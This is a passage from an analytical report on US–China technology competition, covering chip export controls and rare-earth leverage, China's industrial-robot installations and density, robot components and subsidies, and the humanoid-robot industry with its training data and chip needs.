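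H20 sales did not recover much either, reaching only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, whereas Nvidia had earned $17 billion in China in the year before the ban. Even large sales would have added less than some Americans feared. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, said that a million H20s could let China "significantly narrow, if not overtake" the American lead. In raw computing power, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply China already has. They would have helped more with inference, because the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100.

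China's leverage may therefore have secured permission to import chips, but it has added almost no compute. Large imports of H200s would provide more compute than China can make for itself in the next few years, but Beijing has refused them. Its refusal makes sense if it cares more about building up Huawei than about a few years of extra compute. Washington had also just shown with the H20 that it could abruptly cut off a permitted chip.

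The threat to magnet supplies also hasn't stopped the United States from tightening its controls. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned firms more than a set amount of compute. The limit, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's own unit, works out at about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 has. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also restricts chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the United States enforces it strictly, Chinese labs could lose much of the compute they rent abroad.

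According to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury has also been central to the trade talks, so the officials who negotiated over magnets presumably knew the risk. AsiaOne links the tougher policy to Huang's resignation from Nvidia that month, which left the company without an ally of Trump's at its head. China promised to retaliate, but it extended the gallium suspension five days after the rule took effect.

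### American data centres and Chinese electrical equipment

China could also pressure the United States by withholding equipment that data centres need, such as transformers, switchgear and batteries. This could delay the use of American chips, but it would not bring China any.

The United States buys much of this equipment abroad. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would meet about 80% of American demand for large power transformers in 2025 and half the demand for smaller distribution transformers. Mexico and South Korea are the main foreign suppliers of large transformers. China supplied a little over 40% of American battery imports in 2025, and roughly 30% or less of imports in the main categories of transformers and switchgear. Even if China supplied 30% of imported large transformers, losing them would remove only about a quarter of American supply (0.3 × 0.8). These shares exclude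 Chinese parts in equipment from other countries, so actual dependence is somewhat greater.

Losing a quarter of transformer supply would still hurt, because buyers already wait years for some transformers. But transformers last for decades, so an embargo would delay new data centres without shutting existing ones. Batteries are the greater weakness, because developers increasingly use them to get around grid limits. China's suspended October controls would have covered some battery materials and technology, so Beijing has already prepared one way to restrict them.

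### How long the leverage will last

Japan's experience suggests that a country can reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths, but slowly. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China cut its shipments to Japan. The Japanese government then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company that refines its ore in Malaysia, and Japanese manufacturers learned to use less dysprosium. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to 60% over around a decade.

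The United States is spending more and trying to move faster. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. Without the guarantee, Chinese producers could drive a new competitor out of business by cutting their prices. MP Materials plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year once it opens a second factory, which it expects to do in 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024, including roughly 7,000 directly to the United States.

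Dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace. Lynas began producing small amounts of dysprosium in Malaysia in May 2025, becoming the first company to produce it commercially outside China.

Stockpiles can help in the meantime. At $100 per kilogram, a year's supply of the magnets the United States buys directly from China would cost about $700 million, very little compared with what American companies spend on data centres. However, manufacturers order magnets in particular shapes and grades, and many other magnets arrive inside finished motors, so a stockpile of standard magnets would not keep every factory running.

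If the new plants open on schedule, China's control of the magnet supply will begin to weaken in about 2028, when Huawei will probably still be far behind Nvidia. China may therefore lose much of this leverage before its chip shortage ends. Each new export restriction also gives other countries more reason to pay for alternatives.

The United States and its allies also have leverage over China. Rhodium Group notes that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, relies on foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to service its chipmaking machines. It says Washington uses some controls, such as those on design software, for bargaining, but it expected Washington to keep the controls on chipmaking machines. China's leverage has not secured the most advanced of those machines, which would do more for its long-term supply of compute than a few shipments of H20s.

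The talks may still have weakened those controls indirectly. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had tried for more than 40 years to make American export controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He asked why allies should keep restricting sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade away its own restrictions. If Japan or the Netherlands stopped restricting those sales, China would gain far more than it did from the H20.

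China also needs foreign customers. Its carmakers, for example, have relied on exports to make up for falling sales at home, and a long embargo on magnets would invite tariffs on those exports. The threat of an embargo is most useful to Beijing in short disputes, but its negotiators would probably need a much longer dispute to win access to the best chips or the machines that make them.

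## The 354,000 factory robots installed in 2025

Rare-earth magnets also drive the joints of factory robots. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

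China now installs nine times as many robots a year as the United States but has only about five times as many in use, so the gap in working robots is growing. China had 2,027,000 at the end of 2024, twice as many as three years earlier (IFR, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025). The United States had 393,700 (IFR, *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025). With the 2025 installations added and worn-out machines subtracted, China probably has about 2.3 million of the five million robots in use worldwide.

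The federation expects Chinese installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, reaching between 430,000 and 518,000 that year. It forecasts 806,000 worldwide in 2029, so China's share would be between 53% and 64%. Growth looks faster so far in 2026. China's output of industrial robots in August was 34.6% higher than a year earlier, according to 环球网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026), though some of those robots will go abroad.

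Three industries bought 72% of China's new robots. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and Popa's *China installs 59% of new factory robots as EU installations fall 11%* (2026).

| Buyers in China | Robots, 2024 | Robots, 2025 | Change | Chinese makers' share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | +16% | 59% |
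| Motor vehicles | 57,200 | 78,900 | +38% | 31% |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | +44% | 90% |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | about 5,600 | −37% | 80% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | about 500 | −92% | 100% |
| All buyers | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% | 57% |

Robot demand in the United States depends more on one industry than it does in China. US carmakers installed 13,500 of the country's about 38,000 new robots, or 36%, according to the preliminary count in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

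A few large orders or bad data could explain the collapse in textiles, so the smaller numbers call for some caution. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, warn that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, and that robot start-ups may inflate their sales. Inflated sales are the greater risk to the federation's count because it gathers its data from robot suppliers. Established suppliers to carmakers and electronics firms have less reason to exaggerate.

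### What the robots do and how little AI they use

Most industrial robots are arms that weld, cut, assemble or move parts. To set up a welding robot, an engineer typically guides the arm to each point along the seam with a handheld control, saves the positions and sets the speed. The controller then repeats the path to within a fraction of a millimetre until someone changes the program. The robot doesn't learn from repeating the weld, and if a part is missing, it will carry on as if the part were there unless a sensor stops it.

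Some robots do use AI, such as a small neural network that can use camera images to find a part lying at an odd angle in a bin or spot a bad weld. These networks run on modest processors in the factory, and the robots otherwise follow fixed rules. In *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, the IFR expects AI to become widespread in traditional industrial robots only over the next five to ten years.

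The count of 354,000 therefore measures automation and is very weak evidence about AI. American chip controls barely affect these machines, since a factory can run thousands of them without a single advanced AI chip. For the same reason, the robots do not yet help China get more out of the AI it has. They could matter for AI later if China can upgrade them, or if experience with them makes better robots easier to adopt.

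### Robots per worker

Robot totals favour a country with a very large workforce. Robot density, the number of working robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, measures how automated the average factory job is. For years the federation's figures put China ahead of the United States on this measure too. IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* reported 470 robots per 10,000 workers in China in 2023, compared with 295 in the United States.

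The federation's robot density for China was almost three times too high because it left out most manufacturing workers. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael divided the number of robots by the density and found that the federation had assumed a workforce of about 37 million. That is close to an official count that covers only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy. China's 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Using the 105 million employees lowers the density to 167 robots per 10,000 employees.

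In April 2026, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* switched to newer Chinese labour data and cut the federation's estimate of China's robot density to 166 for 2024. China dropped to 22nd in the world. The United States is eighth with 307, and South Korea leads with 1,220. The old figure of 470 is still in use, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues use both numbers in the same article.

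The blogger's 167 robots per 10,000 workers and the federation's 166 agree partly by chance. The federation's figure is for a year later, when China had about 270,000 more robots. It implies a workforce of about 122 million, close to the census total including the self-employed. Without the self-employed, the density in 2024 would be about 193. On either count, American factories have far more robots per worker than Chinese ones.

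In 2025, China installed about 29 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and the United States installed about 30. Nearly all of the nine-to-one gap in total installations comes from China's larger manufacturing workforce.

Relative to output, however, China is automating much faster than the United States. China makes about 28% of the world's manufactured goods by value and buys 59% of the new robots, while the United States makes about 16% and buys 6%. China therefore installs about five times as many robots per dollar of manufacturing output. This differs so much from the per-worker comparison because an American factory worker produces roughly five times as much value as a Chinese one, at market prices.

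China's robot density grew by 17% in 2024, while North America's grew by 4%. If both rates continued, China would overtake the United States around 2030. In Demaitre (2026), *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, Jeff Burnstein, head of the American automation industry's association, also expects China to "advance quickly". China may take a few years longer to overtake the United States, because if installations grew by 5% to 10% a year, the stock of robots would grow by a smaller percentage each year.

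Robot use also varies widely between Chinese factories, which the national average doesn't show. Chang'an, a carmaker in Chongqing, runs a plant with more than 2,000 robots and self-driving vehicles, while many small workshops have none. The large plants matter most for exports of cars or phones, but the workshops matter more for replacing retired workers across the economy.

### Who makes China's robots

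A decade ago China imported nearly three-quarters of its robots. In 2025 Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in the country, or 55%. That share was down from 57% because their sales grew by 15% while foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%.

China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) attributes the foreign growth to demand for high-end robots. Carmakers, which buy mostly foreign brands, did order many more robots, but metal and machinery firms, which buy mostly Chinese brands, increased their orders by even more. By a rough calculation, if Chinese makers had kept their 2024 share of each industry, they would have kept about 57% of the whole market. They must therefore have lost share within at least one industry. Their overall share fell only two percentage points after rising ten the year before, but the drop suggests that foreign makers are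 still hard to replace.

Some foreign-brand robots are made in China. ABB and Fanuc, two of the largest foreign makers, have factories in Shanghai, so China would keep some of these companies' production capacity even if trade stopped.

Chinese makers do best where nobody used robots before. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Xinhua that they have learned to build robots "just fit for the purpose" (*China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says*, 2026). A furniture factory, for example, may need an arm that is cheap and easy to set up more than one accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. China's share of world robot exports rose from 5.9% in 2020 to 16.7% in 2024. Grant-Chapman and colleagues consider foreign sales a better test of quality than sales at home, where Chinese makers have government support.

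The United States is a weaker producer of robots. None of the ten largest industrial robot companies is American, and the country imports most of its robots from Japan and Germany. Both are allies, so American factories can still buy excellent machines, but they pay more for them.

### Reducers, servo motors and controllers

A typical robot arm has six joints. Each joint needs a servo motor and a speed reducer, and a single controller directs all six. Together, these components make up well over half the cost of the arm's parts.

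The **speed reducer** is a compact set of gears that lets a fast, weak electric motor turn a joint slowly and with enough force to lift a load. The motor spins thousands of times a minute. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to one cuts that speed a hundredfold and multiplies the turning force by nearly as much. There must also be almost no play between the gear teeth. On an arm one metre long, a joint that is off by a sixtieth of a degree moves the tip by 0.3 millimetres, which can ruin a weld.

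Two Japanese companies, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems, long dominated the market for robot reducers. Chinese firms such as Leaderdrive now make many of the small reducers in light arms. China still relies more on Japan for heavy-arm reducers, which must stay accurate for years under large loads. Copying the shape of the gears is much easier than matching the steel, heat treatment and grinding.

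**Servo motors** measure their own position and correct it thousands of times a second. China has caught up fastest here. It has the magnets and a huge motor industry, and the Shenzhen company Inovance sells more servo motors in China than its Japanese and German rivals. China still often imports the most precise encoders, the sensors that measure the motor's position.

The **controller** is a computer that works out how each joint must move to keep the tool on the right path. Its hardware is fairly ordinary, but its software is hard to develop because it must predict how the arm will bend and vibrate at high speed. The leading foreign makers have refined this software over decades. Chinese makers have bought some of this knowledge. Estun, one of the largest, acquired the British motion-control company Trio in 2017. Many controllers also contain foreign chips, but these are older types that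 China can increasingly make itself.

China therefore depends on imports mainly for the most demanding robots, and losing them would hurt carmakers much more than furniture factories. China has a large advantage in ordinary parts. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

Reliability may be harder to match than price. Song Bin, a vice president of the Chinese robot maker Rokae, has said that the company's arms are certified for an average of 80,000 hours between failures, according to 环球网. He considers this closer to what factories need than robots that dance. In a plant running 2,000 such arms nonstop, one would fail every 40 hours on average. If the arms were half as reliable, one would fail every 20 hours. Each failure can stop a whole production line, so a carmaker will pay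 a lot more for reliable arms.

### Subsidies and wages

Beijing made robotics one of the ten priorities of Made in China 2025, and cities subsidize firms' robot purchases. Guangzhou began covering 20% of the price of locally made robots in 2014. Robot makers receive more support than buyers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the government allocated more than $20 billion to the industry in late 2024 and early 2025. That equals about 60% of Chinese industrial robot makers' estimated revenue in 2024, although the total includes loans and investments as well as grants, and some of it went to other kinds of robots.

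Robots are also a good investment without a subsidy. Suppose an installed robot costs 200,000 yuan and does the work of one person who costs the factory 100,000 yuan a year. The robot pays for itself in two years, or in one year if the factory works two shifts. A 20% subsidy shortens the two years to about 19 months, which might persuade a hesitant buyer.

Rising wages have made robots more attractive in China, but they can't explain why China installs as many robots per worker as the United States, where wages are several times higher. Guo and Xu argued that high American wages should give American firms the stronger reason to automate. China makes up for its weaker wage incentive with cheaper robots, public money and a large electronics industry, whose repetitive work suits robots. It also builds many new factories, and planning a new factory around robots costs much less than rebuilding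 an old one.

### An ageing workforce

China's population has fallen every year since 2022. The very large generation born in the 1960s is reaching retirement, and younger people often prefer service jobs to factory work. Births roughly halved between 2016 and 2024, so the next large drop in the number of young workers will come in the mid-2030s, when those children start reaching working age. The United Nations projects that the number of Chinese people aged 15 to 64 will fall by more than a fifth by 2050. The government began raising the retirement age in 2025, but this only delays the decline.

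Some of China's robots only replace workers it is losing. China added roughly 320,000 robots in 2025, after subtracting the old machines it retired. If each robot does the work of three people, these did the work of almost a million, or a little under 1% of the manufacturing workforce. So if the workforce shrank by 1% a year, China would need about as many new robots as it installs now just to keep output steady, unless its workers became more productive in other ways.

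Robots also can't solve the other problems of an ageing society. They don't buy goods or pay into pension funds, and today's robots can't look after frail people. Demand for what the factories make may fall as the population shrinks, and Chinese industry already suffers from weak demand at home.

But ageing also speeds up adoption. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, and that ageing accounted for about a third of the differences in adoption between countries. South Korea, which is ageing unusually fast, has the highest robot density, and Germany and Japan, where ageing began earlier, rank third and fourth. When a factory can't find welders, its owner has little choice but to automate, and workers are less likely to resist a machine that takes over a vacant job. The United States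 has more immigration and a younger population, so its employers have been under less pressure to adopt robots.

Ageing is probably a net weakness for China relative to the United States. It gives China more experience with automation, but a country with as many robots and a growing workforce would produce more. That experience would become much more valuable if AI made robots capable of most factory work, because the number of workers would then matter less.

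### Whether robots made Chinese firms more productive

Chang'an's plant finishes a car every minute, and the company's methods there reportedly cut production costs by 20%. But the factory, its layout and its software are also new, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from the robots.

Studies of many firms face a related problem, because firms that buy robots tend to be larger, better managed and already growing. Chinese studies usually find that firms become more productive after adopting robots. But many identify adopters from customs records of imported robots, so they miss the Chinese-made machines that now account for most installations, and the smaller firms that buy them.

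The best evidence on how robots affect output comes from outside China. Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, in *Robots and Firms* (2021), followed Spanish manufacturers and found that those adopting robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years. They also found that firms already doing better were more likely to buy robots, and tried to correct for this.

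Robots probably have a similar effect in China, but the average gain per robot may be smaller because subsidies encourage some purchases that would otherwise be unprofitable, and each robot saves less money where wages are lower. An increase of 0.36 points a year is modest for an economy and much too small to offset a sevenfold gap in compute.

Higher productivity doesn't necessarily raise profits either. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, but their profit margins fell in the price war.

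### Whether today's robots prepare China for AI-controlled ones

An AI-controlled robot would sense its surroundings and adjust its movements, so it could handle loose cables or parts that arrive in a different position each time. China's experience with ordinary robots would help it build and install these machines, because they need many of the same motors, reducers and engineers. Factories that use robots also already have safety systems, maintenance staff and digital production records. Some firms both buy and make robots. The carmaker XPeng, for example, uses robots in its factory and is developing ones that walk.

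Grant-Chapman and colleagues go further and argue that real-world deployment gives Chinese companies a "decisive lead" in training data. This is doubtful for the robots counted here. An arm that makes the same weld a million times records almost the same movement each time, which shows a model very little about what to do when something changes. Many arms also have no camera, and their owners often keep the data secret. Cars, warehouse robots and remote-controlled machines produce more varied data, and Beijing is trying to persuade companies to pool what they have.

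Japan's experience is a reason not to expect too much from a large installed base of robots. Japan had more industrial robots than any other country for decades, until China overtook it in the mid-2010s, and it still makes many of the best ones. That did not make it a leader in AI or bring rapid economic growth. Owners of reliable fixed-program robots may even be slower to switch to AI-controlled ones, since they have already paid for machines that last more than ten years.

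AI could also reduce the value of China's experience. Setting up a robot often costs as much as buying it, because engineers have to write and test a program for each job. The federation says easier programming is already lowering these costs. If AI models could do most of this work, American factories with few robot engineers would benefit more than Chinese factories with many. The best models for the task might well be American.

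The chips inside the robots would not be a serious obstacle for China. If each of the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 had needed a processor a quarter as fast as an H100, together they would have needed the equivalent of about 89,000 H100s, a tenth of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Training the models that control the robots is harder, because developers need large clusters of AI chips and recordings of robots doing many different tasks.

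## Humanoid robots and the state programme for embodied AI

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a robot, car or drone. Humanoid robots get most of the attention because factories, shops and homes are already designed for human bodies. If humanoids could do most manual work, China's ability to build them cheaply would let it get more physical output from the same AI. Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids, but so far few of them replace a paid worker.

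### The makers and their numbers

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites over 40,000 from the head of a Chinese industry body. The counts probably use different definitions, for instance on whether a robot with wheels instead of legs is a humanoid.

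China has most of the market in all of these counts. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports the highest share. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports the lowest, from the research firm IDC. IDC's figure may be lower because it counted robots delivered in China instead of robots made by Chinese companies.

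Another 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). The table combines Counterpoint's first-half figures with the third-quarter shares and the prices in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

| Maker | Shipped, first half of 2026 | Shipped, third quarter | List price | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
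| AgiBot (Shanghai) | 9,700 | about 4,600 | none found | Shows, guiding visitors, data collection, factories |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | over 7,000 | about 4,200 | $4,900 to $29,900 | Research, education, entertainment |
| UBTech (Shenzhen) | about 1,000 | about 3,200 | none found | Car and electronics factories, reception desks |
| Galbot (Beijing) | over 1,100 | about 800 | none found | Shops and pharmacies |

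Unitree's most popular humanoid, the G1, starts at $13,500. It sold for an average of about 166,400 yuan ($24,000) in 2025, because laboratories often buy versions with better hands and computers. UBTech's robots are larger and far more expensive. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($94,000) each, including services.

American makers ship far fewer humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, puts Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla at between 150 and 500 each. But Tesla now builds far more robots than it ships. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week in August and using most of them for testing,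 training and data collection. At 300 a week, Tesla would make 3,900 a quarter, almost as many as Unitree ships. Shipment counts probably leave these robots out, so they overstate China's lead in production.

Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the company doesn't expect to deliver any to outside customers until about the end of 2027. Elon Musk said the AI, the hands and the robot's durability all need more work. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue in its third-quarter results.

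### Where humanoids work

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data, according to Counterpoint. Another 19% went into services such as guiding visitors, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while Chinese factories install that many ordinary industrial robots in about four days.

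TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses make up more than 70%, but commercial users include shopping centres that rent dancing robots. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. A robot can earn money this way if it can walk, wave and dance, even if it can't handle small parts. The cheapest G1, for instance, doesn't have working fingers.

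Service work is growing fastest. DIGITIMES attributes most of the third quarter's growth to shops, theme parks and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Galbot says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots, some of them in about 200 shops. Its robots fetch medicines in pharmacies that work with the delivery company Meituan.

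Several makers have factory customers. AgiBot has placed groups of its wheeled G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. AgiBot says more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, about one in 20 of those it has sold. Galbot has tested a robot on CATL's battery lines. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S factory robots to 5,000.

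Figure's best-known customer is BMW. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours of running time. This was production work, but running time averaged only about five hours per working day, all on one task. The forearm failed more often than any other part.

Counterpoint Research's earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. That is four times their share in the first half of 2026, and such a rise seems unlikely unless the robots become much more productive.

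UBTech told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. A robot working three shifts at half a person's speed would do the work of one and a half people. If the robot cost 640,000 yuan and each worker cost 100,000 yuan a year, it would save 150,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in a little over four years, provided it lasted that long and needed no repairs. At 80% of a person's speed, it would take less than three years. A conventional robot arm can pay for itself in one or two years.

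### How a robot learns a task

To teach a robot a task such as folding shirts, developers train a model on recordings of people doing it. Storing fixed positions, as engineers do for an ordinary factory robot, doesn't work because each shirt lies differently.

In the most direct method, a person steers the robot with a virtual-reality headset, special gloves or a second pair of robot arms. A computer records the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands many times a second. Developers can also film people doing the task with their own hands. Filming is cheaper and faster, but a person's hand has a different shape from a robot's, and a video doesn't show how hard the fingers press.

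The developers then train a model to predict the operator's next movements from the camera images and a written instruction such as "fold the shirt". Most start with a model that has already learned from text and pictures on the internet, so it can recognise a shirt before it sees any robot data. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

A robot that only copies people has trouble recovering from mistakes. If it grips a shirt a centimetre too far to the left, it may face a situation that never appears in the recordings it learned from, and its next movement may be worse. Developers therefore let the robot try the task while a person watches and takes over when it goes wrong, then add these corrections to the training data. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. Physical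 Intelligence, an American start-up that makes robot models, reported in 2025 that combining corrections with reinforcement learning more than doubled its robots' output on some of its hardest tasks.

Even small error rates matter in long tasks. If a task has n steps, and the robot succeeds at each with probability p, then:

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

If a task has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it finishes the task only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 95% of the time. A video of one successful attempt therefore gives little idea of whether a robot is ready for a factory.

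Robot makers supply nearly all the figures on how humanoids perform at work. Independent tests are more common for AI models that control simple robot arms. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) reports more than 300 trials of a Physical Intelligence model by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Without extra training, the model succeeded in 20% to 50% of attempts at simple tasks in their laboratory. Newer models are better, but no factory could use a robot that succeeded half the time. According to the report that Lambert cites, the Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories work on specific tasks in supervised areas.

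### Whether more robots lead to better robots

Some argue that China's lead in robot production will become a lead in AI, because more robots in use will record more data for training better models, which will in turn help sell more robots. Language models could learn from text already on the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so the country with the most robots might build the largest one.

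There is good evidence that more data helps. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and tested the resulting models about 15,000 times. They found that performance in unfamiliar places improved as a power law, a relationship of this form:

failure rate = a × N⁻ᵇ

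Here N is the number of different places and objects in the data, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. If b were 0.5, each tenfold increase in N would cut the remaining failures by about two-thirds.

Variety matters in the data used to train robots. Lin and colleagues found that once they had enough demonstrations from one place, more from the same place added little. Four people collected enough well-chosen, varied demonstrations in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. They recorded the movements with hand-held grippers, so they didn't need a robot to collect the data.

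Physical Intelligence found something similar with robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms. In *π0.5* (2025), it trained models on data from up to about 100 homes. The model trained on data from all of them did about as well in an unfamiliar home as one that had trained in that home. A hundred homes is few compared with the 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

Data from one kind of robot can also help train another. The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. On average, one model trained on the pool succeeded 50% more often than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had a lot of data, only a larger model benefited from the pool. Most of the robots were single arms with simple grippers, which are much more alike than a gripper and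 a five-fingered hand.

If data transfers well between different robots, recordings from the Chinese company AgiBot can help Unitree, another Chinese robot maker, but they can also help an American company that obtains them. AgiBot has published a dataset of about a million recordings from 100 robots, roughly 3,000 hours in all. It reported that models trained on this data did 30% better than models trained on Open X-Embodiment, but the tests used AgiBot's own robots, which gave its data an advantage.

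The American start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, 90 times as much as in AgiBot's dataset. It was adding 10,000 hours a week and found that larger models kept improving as the data grew. The company built this collection although the United States had no large humanoid industry.

China's fleet of humanoids is so far a poor source of this kind of data. A robot that dances at a wedding produces no data on handling car parts, and a university might not share its recordings with the manufacturer. According to *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), China has an unusually wide range of factories to learn from, but its developers often struggle to get the data. Some industry leaders have asked the government to open the datasets of its agencies and state-owned companies.

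Tesla plans to solve its own data shortage by building 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. That would be up to half the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and all of Tesla's robots would be collecting data on useful work. A rich company can therefore buy much of the data that China might get from its larger market. China's production lead would matter more if large numbers of its robots did varied paid work, because customers would then pay for the data collection.

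### Chips for training and chips on board

Robot models have so far needed much less compute than the largest language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models for handling objects used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. Nvidia said it used about 50,000 H100-hours for the main training of GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoids. In theory, Huawei's data centre at Horinger could do the same work in under 40 minutes. China's shortage of chips does not prevent it from training models of this size.

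The chip shortage could become a constraint on humanoid robots as robot models change. Counterpoint describes a shift towards combining VLAs with "world models", which predict what will happen next in a scene. This lets a robot compare the likely results of several movements before it makes one. But predicting video takes far more compute. Nvidia trained its first Cosmos world models on 10,000 H100s for three months, or about 22 million H100-hours, more than 400 times as much as GR00T N1 took. Horinger would need 11 days at full speed to do the same training, and a company usually trains many trial versions before the final one. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer list limited access to advanced chips, for both training and inference, among China's main weaknesses in embodied AI.

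The robot also needs an onboard processor, because it can't wait for a distant data centre to respond when a cup starts to slip. Figure's Helix system, announced in 2025, divides the work between two models. One model, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), interprets the scene and the instruction up to nine times a second. The other, much smaller, turns that interpretation into joint movements 200 times a second.

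Many Chinese makers rely on Nvidia for this processor. When Nvidia launched its Jetson Thor robot computer in August 2025, it named Unitree, UBTech, AgiBot and Galbot among the first Chinese companies to adopt it. The module cost about $3,000 in bulk and does roughly a quarter as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. It would add 22% to the cost of Unitree's $13,500 G1, but only about 3% to the cost of one of UBTech's factory robots.

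If Washington banned sales of these modules, Chinese makers would have to redesign their robots and adapt their software, but they would have alternatives. The carmaker XPeng puts three chips of its own design in its humanoid, IRON, and other Chinese companies design processors for cars. Making the most advanced of these chips in China would be harder than designing them, but even a large number of robots needs little compute in total.

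### Provincial funds and data-collection centres

Beijing is interested in embodied AI because it wants to use AI in what it calls the real economy, the production of physical goods and essential services. In March 2025 the government's annual work report named embodied AI as an industry of the future for the first time. That October the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended making it a new driver of growth in the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer call this the clearest sign yet that the leadership is betting on embodied AI for the long term. Officials hope that robots will raise productivity and help look after the elderly. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has also described machines that could observe a battlefield and act with little human direction.

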